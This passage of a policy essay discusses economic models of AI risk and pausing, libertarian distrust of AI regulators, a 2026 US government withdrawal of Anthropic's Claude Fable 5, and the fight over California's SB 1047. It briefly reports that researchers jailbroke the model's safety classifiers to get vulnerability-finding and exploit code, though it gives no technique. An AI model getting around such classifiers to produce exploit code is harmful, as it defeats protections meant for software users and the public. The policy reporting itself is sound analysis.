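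The objection about goals is about the likelihood of catastrophe, which neither model tries to estimate. On other dangers, Growiec and Prettner reply in the 2026 revision that humanity would probably survive at least a few hundred thousand years if natural disasters were the only threat. They think nuclear and biological weapons might cut that to a tenth or a hundredth, but that AI without reliable alignment would still be a much larger threat.

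### Waiting to learn or learning by using

People can also adopt AI gradually and learn about its dangers as they go. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that every industry can use and that may turn out to be very harmful. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to give it up. Each year without bad news makes a disaster seem less likely, so the best plan in the model is to start where the harm would be smallest and let other industries follow as confidence grows.

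In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth eventually makes slower adoption better, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. And if the benefits will keep growing quickly for a long time, losing the first few years of them matters little. Private firms adopt too fast because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry or, if those are impractical, a ban in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

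Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reached the opposite conclusion from Acemoglu and Lensman by changing one assumption. In their model, evidence of harm comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". He assumed instead that evidence comes only from real use, so people learn nothing by waiting.

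Suppose an AI system brings $10 billion of benefits a year and has a 40 percent chance of also doing $30 billion of damage a year. A regulator is planning for two years, and one year of learning is enough to reveal whether the system is harmful. The average results are:

| Regulator's choice | If learning requires use | If learning only takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, withdraw it if harmful | gain of $4 billion | gain of $4 billion |
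| Adopt now, with no way to withdraw it | loss of $4 billion | loss of $4 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | zero | gain of $6 billion |

Adopting now loses $2 billion on average in the first year, because the expected damage of $12 billion exceeds the benefit. In the second year, a regulator who can withdraw the system keeps it only if it is harmless, which is worth $6 billion on average. A regulator who waits gets the same $6 billion without the first year's loss, but only if a year of waiting reveals whether the system is harmless. Otherwise the expected loss is unchanged, and the regulator never adopts the system. If nobody can withdraw the system after adoption, waiting is better whether or not it reveals anything.

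Gans's assumption is reasonable for harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which depend on how millions of people use a system, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to withdraw the technology. Some evidence of danger can also appear before wide adoption. In August 2026, Gans wrote that the evidence he had been waiting for had arrived, and he was describing agents that OpenAI was testing.

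Neither model separates building an AI system from using it. If a government delays a system's release, its developers can keep studying it and gathering evidence. If the government stops companies from training stronger systems, researchers can study only the weaker ones, as Cowen argued in 2023. Learning by doing is therefore a better argument against halting training than against delaying release.

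### If p(doom) is 0.1, 1 or 10 percent

If the choice is between AI and no AI at all, Jones's formula with *γ* at 2 implies that even Cowen's half a point of extra growth is worth the risk when p(doom) is 0.1 percent. If p(doom) is 1 percent, half a point is not enough, but either growth of 10 percent a year or ten more years of life would be. If p(doom) is 10 percent, no amount of wealth could justify going ahead, and only a very large increase in life expectancy could.

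A one-year pause costs much less than a ban, so a smaller danger can justify it. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, as Cowen estimates, a year's delay lowers consumption by about half a percent from then on. Since a year of life is worth at least six times yearly consumption, this loss is at most as bad as a rise in extinction risk of about 0.08 percentage points. A pause that cuts the risk by more than that is worth the lost income.

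Delaying medical advances can make a pause much more harmful. If AI would immediately halve a death rate of 1 percent a year, the change behind Jones's 200-year lives, a year's delay would lead to the additional deaths of 0.5 percent of the population, or about 40 million people worldwide. The pause would have to cut the extinction risk by another 0.5 percentage points to save as many people now alive.

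| p(doom) | Share of the risk a one-year pause must remove, counting income only | Counting income and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | more than all of it |
| 1% | 8% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 6% |

At a p(doom) of 0.1 percent, the lost growth outweighs the safety benefit of almost any pause. At 1 percent, the answer depends on how soon AI would save lives and how much safer researchers could make it in a year. At 10 percent, a pause is worthwhile even if it removes only a small part of the risk, though if AI brought growth of 10 percent a year, the pause would have to remove up to a fifth of it. An optimist who accepts a p(doom) of 10 percent and still opposes a pause therefore has to argue that it would barely improve safety, or that it would make things worse by letting a less careful country take the lead.

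## Why do these writers distrust government control of AI?

Governments would have to carry out any pause or safety rule, and the optimists expect them to do it badly. They argue that officials know too little about AI, that companies will control the agencies that regulate them, that agencies will use their powers beyond their original purpose, and that restraint at home will let China take the lead. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best public model, which tested all four claims.

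### Cochrane's case against regulating in advance

John Cochrane made the broadest argument in "Just Relax", a 2024 essay in *The Digitalist Papers*, Stanford HAI's collection on AI and democracy. The collection summarizes his thesis as "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy."

Cochrane, whom Sooran quotes in *Cochrane's Law*, wrote that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political effects of a new technology, from movable type to Twitter. If officials can't foresee what AI will do, they can't write sensible rules for it. He would let harms appear and then deal with them, as people did with cars and industrial looms. He doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules that now govern the Boeing 737 without putting an end to flying.

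In *AI Must We Act Now*, a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane applied economists' usual test for regulation. Anyone who wants a new rule should first document a market failure and then show how the rule would fix it. He said that nobody had done this for AI.

Kolt (2024) argued that AI companies have too little reason to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of harms spread across society. A company's customers have no reason to pay for the safety of strangers whom a hacker might attack with its model. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article that shares Cochrane's distrust of new technology laws, holds that the common law already has general tools for such problems. It also warns that special laws for new technologies protect established companies and suppress experiments. Liability works well when victims can sue and the company can pay, but it works badly for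 a pandemic, which would bankrupt any developer long before it had compensated everyone.

The airplane example is good evidence against writing detailed rules too early. But regulators now certify each new airliner before it carries passengers, which is the kind of advance approval Cochrane opposes for AI. His Covid example also weakens his case. He thinks an engineered virus almost certainly caused Covid, though its origin is still disputed, and he concludes that gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, was what needed regulating. If he is right, the harm that governments waited for was a pandemic that killed millions of people.

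### What agencies get wrong

Cowen's version of the expertise argument is about staff and organization. His March 2026 column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", argued against nationalizing AI or slowing it down. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI companies would become part of a government-led security project, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium on AI data centers. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen replied that private companies had built the strongest models even in China, where the state controls much more of the economy. He added that governments have a poor record with advanced software and that leading AI researchers earn tens of millions of dollars. He wanted the government to buy AI carefully from private companies instead.

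That is a strong argument against a government AI laboratory but a weaker one against a testing agency, which would also struggle to hire people but needs far fewer of them.

Cochrane is the main source of the argument about capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it to keep competitors out. His examples are telephones, airlines and trucking, which the United States began deregulating in the 1970s. By his account, the safety arguments for the old rules turned out to be wrong, and the rules did harm competition. He expects the same from AI because a model costs billions to develop and rivals can soon imitate it. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, more crudely accused safety advocates of spreading fear as a strategy for capture.

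Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 fit this theory only partly. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, they would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A company trying to shut out startups would not exempt them, though it might still gain if the rules discouraged startups from growing past the threshold.

Cochrane's fear of mission creep, the spread of an agency's powers beyond their original purpose, is mostly a fear of censorship. Chatbots are a means of communication, so he expects officials reviewing a new model to start by asking it who won the 2020 election. He cites *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal pressure on social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed it in 2024 without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. People with very different politics share this worry. When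 the Trump administration began considering model reviews, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported fears that officials would block models they considered "woke" or demand favors from companies.

Nuclear power is the optimists' favorite example of the harm excessive fear can do. Cochrane says that regulators stifled it in the 1970s over small doses of radiation, which made climate change worse. Pethokoukis also used the example in Faster, Please!'s *How to give a commencement speech about AI without getting booed*. Ryan Bourne, who interviewed Cochrane for Cato, compared approving AI models to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Economists often complain that the agency is blamed for approving harmful drugs but seldom for delaying useful ones, because patients who die waiting rarely know what would have saved them. Dean Ball compared SB 1047,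 which at first included a new state AI regulator, to an imaginary 1984 law on personal computers.

Many safety advocates also find these examples persuasive, at least about reactors and drugs. Mowshowitz wants to abolish the FDA, but he favors rules for AI because he thinks a mistake with it could be permanent. Examples of overcautious agencies don't address that concern.

### State capacity libertarianism

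Cowen is enthusiastic about markets but also wants a government that can do what it sets out to do. He called this combination "State Capacity Libertarianism" in Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020), where he argued that traditional libertarianism could not deal with problems such as climate change. He distinguished a strong state from a large one. He thought Denmark's government was too big but its citizens were free and secure. America, he wrote, is overregulated in some areas, but in others its governments lack capacity and can't fix traffic congestion or do much to improve schools.

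Hammond (2020), in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, welcomed the idea as a description of people who think capitalism works better with high-quality government. The Mises Institute's *Thoughts on Tyler Cowen's "State Capacity Libertarianism"* called skilled technocratic management a "pipe dream" with no political constituency.

The doctrine could support either a competent AI regulator or having no regulator at all. Cowen's list of tasks for a strong state includes effective laws for "the new world of the internet", but he added that he was not calling for massive regulation of big technology companies. He also warned that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, citing Japan and Germany. On the other hand, he wrote that people who want to privatize education should still improve public schools in the meantime. By the same reasoning, someone who would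 prefer the government to stay out of AI should still want its officials to be competent if they are going to intervene anyway.

Cowen's 2020 essay treated weak government as a problem to solve. It fits best with a small expert body that can test models and advise the government but has no general power to license models. His 2023 essay on AI instead cited weak government as a reason not to expect governments to slow AI down together.

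In July 2026, he signed a statement on AI's economic effects that called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement along with the names of sixteen Nobel laureates. Cochrane mocked its call to steer AI's effects when, by its own account, nobody understands them. Noah Smith did not sign, and he titled his Noahpinion post about it after the politician's fallacy: something must be done, this is something, so we must do this.

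### From Mythos to the Fable 5 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. About fifty companies got access, and the White House opposed a plan to raise that number to 120. Fourteen months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in Paris. By May the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to theirs. On June 2, according to LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2026), President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary cybersecurity review before release.

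Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later. It used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around these safeguards. In *The Once and Future Fable 2*, Mowshowitz collected the conflicting accounts of the next day. People close to Anthropic said the government demanded that the company withdraw the model within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. A White House official said the administration had begged the company for hours to cooperate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more information and did not agree to withdraw the model.

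That afternoon, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the technical dispute. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, weaker ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but a group of prominent security specialists also said that other models could reproduce the results. These results don't show that the models are equally dangerous, since a model may recognize a flaw in code it is shown but be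 unable to search a large system for flaws.

Officials first demanded that Anthropic make the safeguards impossible to circumvent, which security experts said nobody could do, but they settled for much less. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organizations, more than 100 companies and agencies according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6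 model to vetted partners.

### The reaction

Cowen warned in his June column for The Free Press that the order could cripple AI progress in America and abroad. In an extract in Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026), he predicted that blocked exports would delay AI adoption in some countries and push others toward China.

Mowshowitz (2026) was just as hostile to the order, calling its justification flimsy at best in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. Two days later, he described the result as close to the worst possible licensing system, because it had no fixed rules and depended on officials who did not understand the technology. But he thought Anthropic should have withdrawn the model when asked and argued afterward, and he warned that next time the company might be wrong about the danger. He also thought the order had one benefit, because after the government had done something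 more drastic than most safety advocates dared to propose, nobody could say that it would never act.

Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, argued that America already had an informal licensing system for AI, with secret and changing requirements. He thought the administration's insistence that it was not regulating AI had become an excuse to avoid laws limiting its own power. Adam Thierer, a longtime advocate of letting companies innovate without asking permission, and Neil Chilson compared the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk. They called on Congress to set clear standards for frontier model safety.

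The episode supports some of the optimists' complaints about government better than others. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, noted that no reporting showed specialists at CAISI or the National Security Agency taking part in the decision. CAISI later tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The government therefore had some expertise, but senior officials apparently did not use it. Hiring more experts would not have helped unless officials had been required to listen to them.

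The evidence of capture is mixed. Calls from Amazon and at least five other companies led to the order, but the companies' motives are unclear, and the order hurt a leading developer rather than a newcomer. The settlement looks more like what Cochrane feared. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic hopes it will become a basis for industry-wide rules.

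Of these writers' concerns, mission creep has the best support. Officials used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods from foreigners, to take a product away from Americans. Some also complained about the politics of a security expert who had defended Anthropic. But Congress had never created an AI regulator, so the officials stretched an old power. Declining to create a regulator therefore did not prevent the abuse that Cochrane expects from one.

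### Building capacity early, or simply stopping

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI draw the opposite conclusion from government's weakness. They concede that AI will be unusually hard to regulate well and that heavy rules now could stifle useful innovation. But an agency needs years to hire experts and learn how to test models. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it may be ready too late. They want governments to gather information, protect whistleblowers and practice testing now, and to decide later whether stronger rules are necessary.

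This answers the argument about expertise but not the one about mission creep. A government that can test models well is also better able to control them for bad reasons. Legislators could reduce that risk by separating the power to test a model from the power to block it, and by requiring officials to convince a court before they block one. Anthropic's June proposals included court review, with an exception for imminent risks. Mowshowitz pointed out that the government had just treated Fable as an imminent risk.

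Other safety advocates accept much of Cochrane's criticism of regulators and therefore prefer an international halt to AI development. Enforcing a ban on training larger models takes less technical skill than judging whether each one is safe. The Fable order partly supports this, since the government stopped a model within a day but then needed nearly three weeks and a good deal of technical work to settle the conditions for its return. An international halt would also require inspectors who could detect secret training and governments willing to admit them.

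The order also stopped only one model. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) thought the order would not help because capabilities are rising across the industry. He thought a real solution would require collective action, and he saw no prospect of that.

The strongest reply to the optimists is that without rules made in advance, the government may make them in a panic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a federal AI law, the government can do little except improvise with other powers. Cochrane compares early regulation with patient learning from experience, but in June 2026 the government acted on a Friday afternoon, with an executive order that was ten days old. A law passed in advance would have given Anthropic a standard to meet and a court grounds to overturn the decision, though it would not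 have guaranteed a better decision, since the export powers would still have existed.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Cochrane cites the Chinese treasure fleet of the early 1400s, whose ships were larger than any in Europe. China's rulers then banned ocean voyages, and Europeans took over the seas. He thinks competition between countries is healthy because it keeps any one of them from stopping a new technology. Pethokoukis applied the point to the present in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, writing that American restraint would delight Chinese AI companies and the Chinese Communist Party. Cowen treats the contest as military and expects rivals to build AI weapons whatever America does.

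American companies led Chinese ones in AI in mid-2026, but not by much. Z.ai, a Chinese company, said its open-weight model GLM-5.2 ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 but trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on a set of 36 puzzles from the game Opus Magnum. During the Fable shutdown, Tsai (2026) noted a report that the Chinese security company 360 had unveiled a tool it described as a rival to Mythos. American companies had far more money. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, while DeepSeek raised funds at a valuation of $50 billion.

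America's lead is so small that a long halt to training in America alone would probably end it. Delaying the release of a finished model would set America back much less, because the developers can keep working on the next one. The end of China's treasure fleet voyages is therefore a poor comparison for a testing period of a few weeks, since China's rulers gave up ocean voyages for far longer.

Cowen's June argument about exports is different, because a country can lose customers without losing its technical lead. He cares about those customers partly for political reasons. In The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said that if everyone uses AI made in the West's image, it is arguably the biggest soft-power victory in history. Nineteen days without Fable were too few to show whether buyers would leave for good. Some buyers were already turning to Chinese models for other reasons.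 Microsoft, for example, was considering DeepSeek for one of its Copilot products because American models cost so much to run.

The American lead over China also depends on more than restraint at home. Samuel Hammond, who had welcomed state capacity libertarianism in 2020, asked during the shutdown why the government was punishing a company that opposed chip sales to China instead of threatening Nvidia, which sells the chips. The United States might keep its lead if it slowed American releases while tightening controls on chip exports.

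Cowen has better support for his doubt that the two countries will agree to slow down. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, found little sign of an agreement on AI arms control. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues, however, that talk of an arms race makes a technology with broad economic benefits look like a contest that only one country can win.

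China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones under these rules, so reviewing models before release does not necessarily make a country fall behind. But the Chinese rules are largely about political content, and companies train their chatbots to avoid subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Cochrane expects political content to be the first thing American officials ask about.

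## What did the newsletters say against California's SB 1047, and were they right?

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In between, newsletter writers attacked the bill as an example of the overreach they expected from AI regulators. The legislature kept rewriting it, so some criticisms that were accurate at first were out of date a few months later.

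### What the bill required

The bill covered disasters: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, equally costly crimes that an AI model commits on its own, and other threats of similar severity. It did not regulate deepfakes, discrimination or job losses.

The first text was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Before training a large model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would make one of these disasters significantly easier to cause. A developer that could exclude this was allowed to declare the model safe, under penalty of perjury. Any other developer could still train the model, but had to guard it against theft, be able to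 shut it down, write a safety plan and follow a long list of guidance. It could then test the finished model and declare it safe. No developer needed the state's permission to train or release a model.

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the declaration. It required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster.

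| | February 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or similar in performance | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, or adapted from such a model for over $10 million |
| Safety plan | Sent to the state | Published with secrets removed; attorney general can see all of it |
| Shutdown | All copies in a person's "custody, control, or possession" | Only copies the developer controls |
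| Lying to the state | Perjury, for safety declarations | No perjury clause |
| Largest penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30%, if a violation caused harm or imminent danger |
| Audits | By outsiders "as appropriate" | By an independent auditor every year from 2026 |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, which could charge developers fees | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with no power to charge fees |

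Under the final version, a company that had spent $100 million on computing power would have faced a penalty of at most $10 million for a first harmful violation. A court could also have ordered it to pay damages. Both versions would have protected whistleblowers and required the owners of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

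### The campaign

Ball, a state and local policy analyst, read SB 1047 the night he heard about it. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, Ball (2024) called it a "sweeping regulatory regime" that would effectively outlaw new open-source models and probably end America's leadership in AI if it applied to every model distributed in California. He said in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that the post had received attention mostly because Marginal Revolution linked to it. Mowshowitz, who had also read the bill, considered it a good-faith effort with some loopholes and some risk of overreach.

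The second wave came in late April. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, a letter Cowen published on Marginal Revolution, Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had risked jail over what people did with their computers. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, Mowshowitz noted that the bill had received little attention until a burst of objections on Twitter and Substack. Scott Alexander was at first skeptical of the bill because it came from California's legislature, but in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* he endorsed it and accused many of its opponents of lying about it, or at least heavily misrepresenting it.

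Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute joined the critics on May 14 with *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024). A week later the state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. Brian Chau then published a call to block it, saying it would entrench large companies, hand power to unelected bureaucrats and imprison developers who failed to predict how people would use their models. In June the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a similar case to company founders in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024).

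By August, Anthropic had sent Wiener a letter proposing amendments, and he adopted many of them. Ball had found the letter sensible and hoped for a compromise, but he wrote in Hyperdimensional that the amended bill kept its main flaws. Chau conceded in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways", then described the change as the difference between "nuking silicon valley thrice" and doing it twice.

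### Checking the claims against the text

The critics were least reliable about punishment and most reliable about which companies the early bill would cover.

| Claim | Was it right when made? | Did the amendments meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer who is wrong about safety commits a felony (Ball, February) | No | Yes |
| Developers must guarantee that models have no dangerous abilities (Ball, April) | No, though the standard was demanding | Mostly |
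| New open-weight models become effectively illegal (Ball, February) | No, but the risk to future models was real | Partly |
| The bill covers start-ups as well as giants (Ball, February) | Yes | Yes |
| The required safety standards don't exist (Ball, February and August) | Largely | Partly |
| The Frontier Model Division survives under a new name (Ball and Chau, August) | Partly | Concerns the final version |

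Ball wrote in February that whoever signed a safety declaration would be guilty of a felony if the model turned out to be unsafe. But Alexander pointed out that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and that he signed medical forms under the same penalty all the time without going to jail when a diagnosis was wrong. Under the bill's February text, an unreasonable declaration meant only that the developer still had to meet its other requirements.

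By April, Ball wrote more cautiously of "potential jail time", which was accurate for developers who lied in their certifications. Chau could quote a legislative committee's estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on jailing people under the bill. The California Legislature's April text protected developers who made an error in good faith, provided that they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied. But it also extended the penalty for perjury to annual compliance certificates. An honest developer might reasonably dislike signing such a certificate, but the bill did not make mistakes a crime.

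Ball's claim in April that developers had to "guarantee" their models was also wrong. A developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability could use safeguards instead, if its plan gave "reasonable assurance" that they would prevent a disaster. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that a later version of the bill specified that this did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". According to the article, misreadings of the phrase probably helped get it removed, and the replacement, reasonable care, was likely less rigorous but legally clearer.

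Ball got GPT-4 to write a phishing email to the staff of a wastewater plant, and he thought it quite possible that the bill would require developers to rule out this kind of output. That was unlikely, since the bill required at least $500 million of damage and a model that made the attack significantly easier, and scammers can write such emails without one. His April letter also gave the damage threshold as "tens of millions" instead of $500 million. In August he objected that almost any model can be tricked into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, but he left out that the instructions had to result in mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Alexander agreed that the February wording on cyberattacks was fuzzy. The final version excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

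### Open models and start-ups

The February bill would not have outlawed new open-weight models. It applied to models somewhat larger than any then in existence, and a developer could release a covered model's weights after declaring the model safe. Critics also argued that nobody can shut down copies that strangers have downloaded. The wording of the shutdown requirement was ambiguous, but Wiener's office told the magazine Asterisk that it covered only copies in the developer's possession, and the final text limited it to models "controlled by a developer".

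The long-term worry had more substance. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the bill told developers to account for such changes. Under either version, a developer would have had great difficulty openly releasing a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Alexander accepted this and asked whether even the bill's opponents would want a provably dangerous model available to everyone. By August Ball had narrowed his claim to models at "the frontiers of the future", and he and Alexander agreed fairly closely about what the bill would do to open models. Ball still thought open software had been good for innovation, competition and safety, and he wanted evidence of danger before giving it up, in line with his rule that policy should follow known facts.

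He also asked what would happen if protecting an open model against misuse made it work less well. Mowshowitz answered that reasonable care already means weighing a precaution's drawbacks against its benefits. That is correct in principle, but a developer would have learned how a court weighed them only after a lawsuit.

On start-ups, Ball was right about the version of the bill he read. It covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, however little it had cost. Small open models were already matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, with a fraction of its parameters, so efficient newcomers would eventually have reached the threshold. The April amendments fixed the threshold at the performance of a large model from 2024, which many companies would eventually be able to match as training became cheaper. Alexander acknowledged that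 the computation threshold would become outdated, but he imagined the problem arising in thirty years, whereas small models had caught up with GPT-3.5 in little more than a year.

The $100 million minimum answered this objection. State officials could change the computation threshold, but not the dollar amount, which rose with inflation. Chau's complaint in August that fines could "bankrupt any individual or small company" was wrong, because an individual or small company was very unlikely to have trained a model that expensive. For developers that had, Alexander thought safety testing would probably add less than 1 percent to the cost. He offered to bet that the bill would not drive large AI companies out of California or raise their compliance costs much, but the governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction could not be tested.

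Chau had also predicted that the bill would protect large companies from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would have gained from that protection, all opposed it. Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support after the amendments. Companies can misjudge their interests, but opposition from three of the largest developers is good evidence that they were not behind the bill.

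### Missing standards and the new Board

In February Ball pointed out that developers without a safety declaration would have to implement "all covered guidance". That included advice from the federal standards agency and the state, practices recognized by academic and nonprofit experts, and standards from private bodies. He asked what would happen if these sources contradicted one another, which was one of his best objections. The April amendments shortened the list, and the final version only required developers to "consider" industry practice and official guidance.

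Alexander replied that companies already tested their models for dangerous abilities and that the nonprofit METR had published workable tests. This showed that developers could do something useful, but voluntary tests are not an agreed standard, and neither he nor Ball could know which tests a jury would find sufficient. In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, Rinehart (2024) made the same complaint about the final bill and quoted an Astral Codex Ten reader who had applied negligence law's Learned Hand formula, which compares a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents. By that formula, if AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying a world economy worth $100 trillion, a developer should be ready to spend $10 trillion to prevent it.

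Even a precaution that removed only a thousandth of the danger would be worth $10 billion, far more than a large model cost to train in 2024. But the reader conceded that no such case would reach court, since nobody would be left to sue. The final bill required courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans. Ball had wanted the plan to mostly determine liability, as he thought Anthropic had proposed. The bill made it "relevant but not conclusive", so he was fair to predict that liability would be hard to foresee. He also feared that this would amount to liability without fault, but the bill gave little support for that because it required only reasonable care.

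Mowshowitz replied that developers already owed the public reasonable care under ordinary law. He thought the bill would mainly have made developers publish their plans, explain their choices and undergo audits, so that outsiders could complain before something went wrong.

Chau and Ball were right that the new Board kept some of the old Division's influence. The Government Operations Agency would have needed the Board's approval for its safety guidance, binding audit rules and new computation thresholds. But developers would no longer have sent certificates to a special AI agency or paid its fees. They would have sent compliance statements and incident reports to the attorney general instead.

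Rinehart thought that Mowshowitz and Alexander underestimated regulators' tendency to stretch their powers. Alexander had written that the same bill could be excellent or terrible depending on whether well-intentioned people or idiots interpreted it. Rinehart answered that well-intentioned agencies overreach too, citing the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco as a drug. He also thought that compelling companies to build a shutdown switch raised free speech problems under the First Amendment, but no court ever had to decide the question. Early versions of the bill also required developers and computing providers to publish uniform prices. Rinehart objected to this as price regulation, and the legislature removed that section.

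Ball raised a new problem in August. Developers sometimes test models for weapons knowledge with federal agencies, and the attorney general could demand their full safety plans, including classified material. The final bill reduced this problem by giving way to federal law and exempting products where its requirements conflicted with a federal contract, but developers would still have needed lawyers to work out where the exemption ended. Ball concluded more generally that the federal government should handle such risks, and OpenAI argued the same. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his, but Congress had not passed one.

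### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom (2024) vetoed it, arguing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict rules even to basic functions, regardless of whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and to keep up with a changing technology.

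The last reason is close to Ball's position, and Newsom's warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" could have come from any of the newsletters. But Newsom disagreed with them on other points. He agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He did not mention jail, start-ups or open-weight models.

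Ball and Chau had objected that the early bill could reach small developers, a problem the $100 million threshold solved. Newsom then made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill covered only large developers. Alexander doubted that anyone really held this opinion, and he saw no sign that Newsom planned a stricter bill for small models.

More charitably, Newsom may have wanted to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. That makes sense for a bank that uses a chatbot to approve loans, since officials can inspect the bank. Alexander answered that terrorists who adapted an open-weight model would not obey California's rules on its use. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz called a focus on uses "the path of madness", because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users or on the AI systems themselves. Ball did not want broad regulation of uses either.

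### Did the newsletters defeat the bill?

The writers helped spread the arguments against SB 1047. Ball reached his first large audience through the Marginal Revolution link, and *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the industry group Chamber of Progress, cites an article he wrote for The Orange County Register. Several of the final amendments matched objections he had raised in February.

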